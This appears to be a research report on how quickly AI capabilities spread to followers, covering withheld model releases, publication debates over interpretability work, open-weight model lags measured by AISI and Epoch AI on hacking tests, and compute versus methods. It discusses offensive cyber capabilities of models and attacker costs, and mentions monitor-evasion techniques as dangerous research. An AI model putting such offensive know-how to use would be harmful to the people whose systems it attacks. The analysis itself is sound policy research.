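Several details limit this conclusion. The statement does not specify whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so the gap between them could be days or months. The companies also have closely matched models and similar reasons to test them. The coincidence is therefore good evidence about what a third company with such a model would find, but weaker evidence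 about a programme whose models are a year behind. The flaws were also in existing mathematics, which a sufficiently strong model can search directly. New ways to train a model may take longer to rediscover because testing each idea can require an expensive training run.

The companies are acting as though others could catch up. They note in their statement that other countries have laboratories too, and they now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, which had been several years away. A secret agency might already have found some of the flaws, just as one discovered public-key encryption before academics published it.

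Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that neither company will publish its methods. The announcement still helps a capable reader by revealing that current models can find such weaknesses, that the flaws are mathematical rather than mistakes in particular programs, and that one family of standards is not worth searching. But if the companies had said nothing, banks and governments would have had less reason to hurry, and the US government had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December.

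Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, that repeats the scrambling step fewer times than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use, so criminals could do little with the published details, but cryptographers could build on them.

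### What withholding a model has achieved

Developers have also tried to slow the spread of capability by withholding whole models. OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and described how it worked, but released only a small version because it feared misuse such as automated disinformation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

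Other people copied GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in rented computing power to train. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded Conjecture, had announced a replication earlier that summer and decided not to release it. OpenAI withheld the weights but published the method, which delayed public access to a model of this size by about six months. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so the case is better evidence of how quickly others can copy a model than of the value of the delay.

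Claude Mythos Preview is a more serious test. Daily Nous' *New AI Model Has a Taste for Philosophy* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the model from the general public in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic still published a 245-page description of the model's abilities and risks, so rivals learned what a model could do but could neither use Mythos nor train their own models on its answers.

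OpenAI reported a comparable ability less than five months later. On 1 September, the company announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It planned to release Astra broadly but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. The threshold is OpenAI's own, so reaching it does not prove that Astra equalled Mythos Preview on the same tasks. OpenAI may also have reached it some time before the announcement.

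In both cases others caught up within months. Students could afford to copy GPT-2 from a published description. Only a handful of companies could build something like Mythos Preview, and they were probably working towards it before April. Anthropic's decision may have delayed a hidden programme with modest resources for longer, since the programme had to wait until somebody released or lost control of an equivalent model. OpenAI extended that wait by restricting the same kind of ability.

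### Whether to publish interpretability research

Safety researchers face the same choice over methods. The discussion has centred on interpretability, because anyone who understands how a model works has a better chance of improving it. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, a forum post from 2023, supports this research but argues that it should not all stay public forever. The post says that the field was probably not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable, and that secrecy would probably hinder its growth. But if the field succeeds enough to make a difference to safety, it will probably come across serious gains in capability first. Once that happens, the post favours a network of researchers in several organisations who share findings freely among themselves and promise not to use them to build stronger systems. It adds that openly published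 capabilities research is a much more urgent problem.

Others proposed a graded policy the same year. Researchers would publish most work widely, but show findings with obvious uses for capabilities only to a few trusted people at first, then decide how much more widely to share them. It is hard to tell the two kinds of work apart beforehand. A small number of papers probably account for most of the effect, so five harmless results from a team are weak evidence that its sixth will be harmless.

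Neel Nanda, a leading interpretability researcher, opposed secrecy as a general policy. He thought choosing what to study matters more than choosing what to publish, since a project whose results are too dangerous to share is usually worse than one whose results are safe to share. Stephen Casper agreed that such work is often best avoided. He also noted that many techniques for making models easier to understand make them perform worse, and saw particular value in publishing those.

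Researchers could also compare the benefit and the harm on one scale. The exchange that produced the estimate of under 1% suggests judging a project by

*V* = *s* − *Xa*

where *s* is the progress in safety, *a* the acceleration of AI, and *X* the harm of one unit of acceleration measured in units of safety. A project with 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration is then better than one with 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, as long as *X* is below 9. The formula was an answer to Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, but that researchers should aim for minimal side effects in practice, because competitive pressure and motivated reasoning can distort their judgement. Used honestly, the formula needs the counterfactual speed-up for *a*. A method that somebody else would publish next month has a small *a* however powerful it is,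 and a technique for evading monitors that nobody else is studying may have a large one.

Secrecy slows interpretability research if progress comes from many small improvements rather than a single great insight. A commenter on the 2023 post compared the work to building software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes. If each change improves some quality by 10%, ten of them multiply it by about 2.6. A closed group with a few dozen users would make such changes much more slowly. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in exchange, everyone who trains a model could look inside it and routinely did.

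Another commenter observed that the researchers who follow a policy of restraint will tend to be those who worry most about misalignment. The most capable systems would then come from teams that expect alignment to take care of itself.

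## How many months followers trail the leading models

The examples of GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview each show others catching up with a single model. Researchers have also measured the delay across many models, usually by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service.

### Calculating a lag

The usual method starts with the follower's score on some test. The researcher finds the first leading model that scored at least as well and subtracts the dates:

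lag = *D* − *T*

Here *D* is the follower's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which a leading model had reached the follower's score.

In Raschka's comparison, the open-weight model Amazon Ergo scored 323 on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June 2026, and Amazon published Ergo's weights 175 days later, on 1 December, a lag of almost six months. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, which was 45 points above Ergo's.

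The lag also depends on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the 29 days after its weights came out, because a released model's score stays the same. If each new open-weight leader is *L* days behind at release, and a better one replaces it after *g* days, the average lag is

*L* + *g*/2

With *L* = 64 and *g* = 60, for example, the average is 94 days, so an actor who relies on downloads is further behind, on average, than release-day figures suggest.

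### General ability

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single index of general ability. In October 2025 it reported that the best open-weight models had been an estimated 3.5 months behind the leading models since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a great deal. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but in mid-2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

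Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, was an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of these samples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag was six months.

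The rise from three months to four may not be real. The second study covered only five months and averaged the gaps differently, and its result lies well inside the first study's confidence interval.

Forecasts that the lag will disappear have done poorly so far. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin drew a trend line through one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted the result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, although on a different index.

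In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap moves in cycles, as one company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and then others work out what it did. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the analysts treat as the start of the age of AI agents. They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each new generation of models. But this conclusion rests on only three generations, and it depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of a generation. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight models needed six months to beat it.

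### Hacking ability

A lag in hacking ability gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put open-weight models four to seven months behind. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

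AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 called for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

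The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking.

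AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The simulation also had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run, judging by their developers' advertised prices:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
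| One run on the simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

An attacker could pay for about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model always fails at the same step.

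Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was much closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the leading US models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested its hacking in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Given 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to use one to run code of its own choosing, while the best models succeeded with 20 on average.

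Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. If every run has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries 22 times has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers may not get that many attempts, because each failure can alert the defenders.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, brought open-weight models closer to the frontier in hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Writing for Epoch AI in October, Barry found a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the institute's index of hacking tests, but it only matched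 the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible because a model can gain an ability without being as good at it as the first model that had it.

In the latest measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), AISI tested the models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, although neither completed the hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Kimi's weights came out in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July.

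Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on Raschka's general index. Its developer, Moonshot, may have caused part of the difference. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) before publishing the weights.

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ on how many months GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each trail the leading models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared both on a widely quoted general index. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, including some unpublished problems. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a similar mixture of tests.

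| Basis of the comparison | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | 2 months or less (coding only) | About 2 months |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | 4 months | 5 months |
| Mixed tests, some unpublished (CAISI) | About 6 months | About 8 months |
| Simulated network (AISI) | Almost 7 months | At least 7 months |

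Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different tasks. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best model in CAISI's comparison, both solved at least 96%, so these tests barely separated them. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Followers can also be slow in areas that attract less attention. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly.

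Longer tasks also reveal differences that short ones hide. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubles every *d* months, and a follower is *L* months behind, the leaders can complete tasks

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

times as long. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. Both kinds of model can do a job of an hour or two, but only the closed ones may manage a job of 12 hours. For hacking, The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study of 291 tasks by the firm Lyptus Research. The lag and the recent doubling time were both 5.7 months, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long.

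The same study found that running a model for longer can matter as much as having a newer one. GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that improvement is worth

5.7 × log<sub>2</sub>(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. An attacker with a cheap open-weight model could therefore make up for several months of lag by letting it run longer, provided that it benefits from the extra tokens as much as GPT-5.3 Codex did. GLM-5.2's failure to get past step 11 on AISI's network suggests that more tokens are not always enough.

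A follower can also match a leader's past score and still be well behind the leader's current model. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. It would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

The gap in scores can grow while the lag stays the same. Epoch AI's first study found a gap of 7 points and a lag of 3.5 months, and its second found 8 points and 4 months, so in both cases the leading models were gaining about 2 points a month. If that rate rose to 4 points a month and the lag stayed at 4 months, the gap would double to 16 points.

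### Biases and the case of a hidden programme

All these figures start from public releases, but leading companies have their models earlier. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If a leader holds back its model for *a* days and the follower for *b* days, the true lag is

public lag + *a* − *b*

Cloutier and colleagues suggest a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. If Claude Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would grow from 64 days to 178, minus Kimi's own delay between the end of training and release. Kimi's delay was at least 11 days, because Moonshot was already offering the model through its own service on 24 October. Models that a company never releases make the true lag longer.

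Followers can also score higher than their abilities warrant by training on problems similar to public tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Developers' own figures deserve particular caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but Barry's index placed it six to seven months behind.

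Other biases make followers look worse. According to the forum post, outside companies may host open-weight models badly, which lowers the models' scores. AISI did not adjust its tests to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The lag of open-weight models is only a rough guide to how far a hidden programme trails the leading models. A programme with enough chips can download the best open-weight model, so it need not trail by much more than the published lag. It can also train that model further in secret and end up ahead of any public model. A programme with few chips may be unable to run the best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. For a programme that trains its own models from the start, the gap between countries may be a better guide. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven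 months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

A lag also doesn't measure how much safety research helps followers catch up, since better methods, more computing power and copying all contribute. Safety teams were publishing their work when the lags were measured, and followers might have been slower without it.

### What attackers actually use

Attackers have begun to use these tools. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

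In October, Epoch AI's researchers tested what an attacker could do to the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before users receive the update, which can let attackers work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

The same month brought a wave of serious flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took it as a reason to reconsider how dangerous open models are. Lambert saw the heavy workload of security teams as a sign that people were finding and fixing flaws, and saw large cryptocurrency thefts as poor evidence of a new danger, because that industry had suffered them for years.

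Many attackers may not need a model near the frontier. If they gain mainly from low cost and automation, an open-weight model six months or even a year behind could serve them almost as well. Anyone with access to a leading closed model has no lag, but still has to get around its safeguards. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

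## How much of a lead lies in methods rather than computing power

A developer several months behind the leaders may lack methods, computing power or both, and the lag alone does not show which. Publication can supply only the methods, so each paper gives away part of a lead that comes mainly from better techniques. If the leaders are ahead mainly because they train on more chips, a hidden programme with few chips will stay behind however many papers its engineers read.

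### Splitting performance into its causes

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two causes. They collected data on 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025. For each model they took the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They then fitted the equation

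ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>c</sub> log<sub>10</sub> *c* + *δ*<sub>t</sub> + *ν*<sub>j</sub> + *ε*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds corresponding to the score *y*. On the right, *β*<sub>0</sub> is a constant, *c* is training compute, *δ*<sub>t</sub> is the progress shared by all models from the same period, *ν*<sub>j</sub> is the average advantage of developer *j*, and *ε* is the part of the individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

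The fitted value of *β*<sub>c</sub> is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. This also allows a conversion of the other terms into compute. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.692 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Shared progress was therefore worth

10<sup>0.692/0.789</sup> ≈ 7.5

times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which makes the yearly gain roughly 3.5-fold.

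Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among major developers. Developers' own techniques explained 14–34%, depending on which models were included, and shared progress explained 3–10%. The remaining variation was specific to individual models. Shared progress explains little of the variation because it raises the scores of all models from the same period together, but an outsider who missed it would still be far behind.

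The balance between methods and computing power is different at the frontier and below it. The table shows how much each cause changed the log-odds in two comparisons. One runs from the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, to the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The other runs from the first model to score at least 15%, Google's Flan-UL2, to the smallest model from a major developer to reach that score, Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

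| Cause | Best models | Smallest models scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% while compute grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Better methods cut the compute needed for a modest score of 15% by a factor of 50. That probably overstates the gain from methods, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and its compute figure appears to cover only the retraining.

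Suppose a hidden programme had a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute but equalled OpenAI in everything else. The fitted equation predicts that its model would score about 53% instead of 84.6%. Without the shared progress since the first period, it would score about 36%. Shared methods therefore add about 17 points to the programme's score, while the missing compute lowers it by more than 30. Safety research accounts for only part of the 17 points, because shared progress includes everything that spread through the field.

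The largest gap in the data concerns reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them because they also use a lot of compute when they answer. The data also stop in March 2025, just as these models were becoming common. When the researchers put the ten back, compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, although it was still the largest cause.

A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, does include reasoning models. It tracks the least training compute anyone had used to reach a given score on a general index between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and almost 60-fold by another. Because this measures catching up, it describes a weak actor's position better than measures of frontier progress do. It is also very noisy, with results for single score levels ranging from a twofold to a 30,000-fold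 fall each year. Later models may have gained from training on earlier models' answers, from tuning to the tests and from longer reasoning, which training compute does not count. The post's final estimate is a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

Compute figures for closed models are another weak point, because the companies do not publish them. Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for GPT-4.5, while a commenter on the forum post puts the figure at about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. With the lower figure, compute would contribute 1.9 to the rise in log-odds instead of 2.9, still more than shared progress and OpenAI's own technique together. Leaving out all models with outside estimates of compute did not change the main result.

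The advantage that the leading companies get from their private methods is much less certain. The central estimate is that OpenAI's methods are equivalent to having about ten times the compute of a small developer, but the standard error is so large that anything from a fifth to more than 500 times would be consistent with it. The study is therefore good evidence that compute matters at the frontier, but its estimates are too imprecise to show reliably how much private methods add.

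### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A published method may help a small developer less than a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier estimate that pretraining methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes since pre-transformer designs together improved efficiency 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

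The researchers then compared transformers of several sizes with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text in order. As they raised the accuracy that both designs had to reach, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gave an advantage of 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at those budgets but almost nothing in small training runs. On a logarithmic scale, the two innovations make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. A developer limited to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP might have seen only a 20-fold gain from all the methods of the period.

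The figures for 2023 are uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments whose largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend grows quickly over that range. The direction of the result is more certain. Epoch AI also argues that such innovations favour developers with more compute.

Most safety methods fall outside these measurements. Gundlach and colleagues name instruction training and constitutional AI as methods that make a model more useful without making its pretraining more efficient. A weak actor can apply both to a downloaded model, so safety research could matter more to such an actor than the research's small part in pretraining would suggest.

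Nobody has established whether reinforcement learning for reasoning also depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says it probably does, because a model must sometimes succeed before training can reward its successes, but finds no conclusive evidence. The article also argues that scale-dependent methods are hard to keep from developers who are expanding their compute. For example, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly that somebody would soon notice. Withholding such a method would therefore do little to delay a large rival, but more to delay a small programme that cannot run the experiment.

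### What it takes to invent a method

Inventing a method can require much less compute than benefiting from it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of the time. The original transformer took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on one machine with eight older chips.

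Some methods need many chips but little calculation. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, but only for short tests. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of calculations.

These figures omit failed experiments, the earlier research behind each method and much of the later testing at larger scale. They also omit whatever closed companies keep secret, and methods such as RLHF that developers apply after pretraining. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. Among innovations with measurable compute, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year. If hardware needs also keep growing, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s.

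In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) combines these results with those of Gundlach and colleagues. A group with eight H100s is practically impossible to detect and could invent useful methods. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so somebody has to test them with much more compute.

Publication can save a hidden programme this second expense. When OpenAI reported that RLHF worked on a model with 175 billion parameters, readers learned the method and also the result of a test that few of them could have afforded. A safety paper from a leading company may therefore be more useful to a weak actor than a paper on the same idea from a university group that tested it only on small models.

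### Three ways to make up for a shortage of chips

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer can compete with a rival that has ten times its compute. Such a gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The smaller developer can invent better methods, replicate the rival's methods or learn from the rival's models.

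Epoch AI does not expect smaller developers to invent faster than large ones, because modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. A shortage of chips does encourage invention, and DeepSeek has produced several efficient techniques, but large companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

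Replicating a result takes fewer resources than achieving it first, because knowing that something works removes much of the risk. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their program, RoseTTAFold, used roughly half as much training compute and scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for experiments. Epoch AI adds that large companies also copy small ones, although they cannot copy a hidden programme.

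Learning from a rival's models, usually by training on their answers, seems to help followers most. Epoch AI guesses that this reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold across a broad range of abilities. Epoch concludes that developers short of compute probably cannot close a tenfold gap at the frontier, though it says a breakthrough as big as reasoning models might change this.

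### How DeepSeek followed o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had been used to train the model to reason at length. It showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning, and it included samples of the reasoning. OpenAI kept the details of the algorithm secret and hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. Outsiders could still infer a lot, and *o1 a technical primer* bases much of its reconstruction on the wording of the announcement.

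DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024. It released R1's weights and a description of the method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement.

| Test (single attempt where applicable) | o1-preview | o1, as announced in September | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics examination | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
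| Codeforces, a programming contest rating | 1258 | 1673 | 2029 |

Each company tested its own models, so the conditions may differ. DeepSeek compared R1 with a later version of o1, from 17 December, and reported similar performance on reasoning tasks, according to the reconstruction of the project in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains the training. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*<sub>i</sub> for being correct and in the right format. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

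*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *mean*) / *standard deviation*

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The correct answers then get a value of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes, because it learns only from questions that at least one attempt gets right. The company's base model scored 15.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 77.9% in an experimental version called R1-Zero. If every question were equally hard, a model with a 15.6% success rate would get at least one of 16 attempts right on about 93% of questions. A model with a 0.1% success rate would do so on fewer than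 2%.

OpenAI's announcement supplied little of this. DeepSeek researchers had already published GRPO in February 2024, and the company finished its own base model, V3, that December. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts V3's training at 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek mainly learned from the announcement that the approach worked and roughly where to look. It may also have benefited from OpenAI's earlier models, because V3's training data included web pages containing many answers written by those models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately.

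The DeepSeek case is evidence that a strong developer can replicate a method quickly. It is weaker evidence that a small hidden programme could do the same. Such a programme would have lacked DeepSeek's staff and base model in 2024, although it could have downloaded R1 from January 2025.

R1 also gives a rough idea of what alignment methods add to a model that can already reason. In the last part of training, DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models much like those in RLHF. Over the whole final stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, where another model judges answers to general prompts, rose from 75.6% to 92.3%, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. That stage also included more reasoning training, so the gains can't all be attributed to alignment methods. Still, the pattern resembles InstructGPT's, where training made the model much more useful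 without a comparable gain on standard tests.

### Whether small developers catch up in the long run

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, examine a developer whose budget never grows and a leader whose spending on compute grows exponentially. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and methods. Let *C*<sub>0</sub> be their initial compute, *a* the small developer's yearly growth factor and *b* the leader's larger one, after counting those improvements. If *P* converts compute into performance, the small developer eventually catches up when

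*P*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every such pair of growth factors.

The performance gap between the leader and others always closes if performance has a maximum, such as 100% on a test. If it has no maximum, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than log log *C*. That is extremely slow, so the leader keeps an advantage on most open-ended measures.

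Whether one model's lead over another levels off or keeps growing can depend on how people measure it. Suppose one model makes an error in 1% of steps and another in 0.1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, and further improvement in the better model can hardly widen that gap. But the longest task that each completes half the time is about 69 steps for the first and 693 for the second, and this ratio can keep growing as the better model improves.

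Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limits on compute only delay a hostile actor from gaining abilities that become harmful once they reach a fixed level. Their result concerns the distant future, and a lead may widen for years before it narrows.

The assumption of shared progress matters most for published research. If leaders keep some methods secret, small developers catch up more slowly, but they stop catching up only if shared progress stops entirely. A developer with a fixed budget that needs ten times its present compute to reach some capability illustrates how much publication could matter. Barnett reports that hardware gives about 1.3 times as much compute per dollar each year, and that better pretraining methods cut the compute needed to about a third.

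| Methods the developer can use | Combined yearly gain | Time to reach the capability |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3.9-fold | 1.7 years |
| All except a tenth of the progress | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
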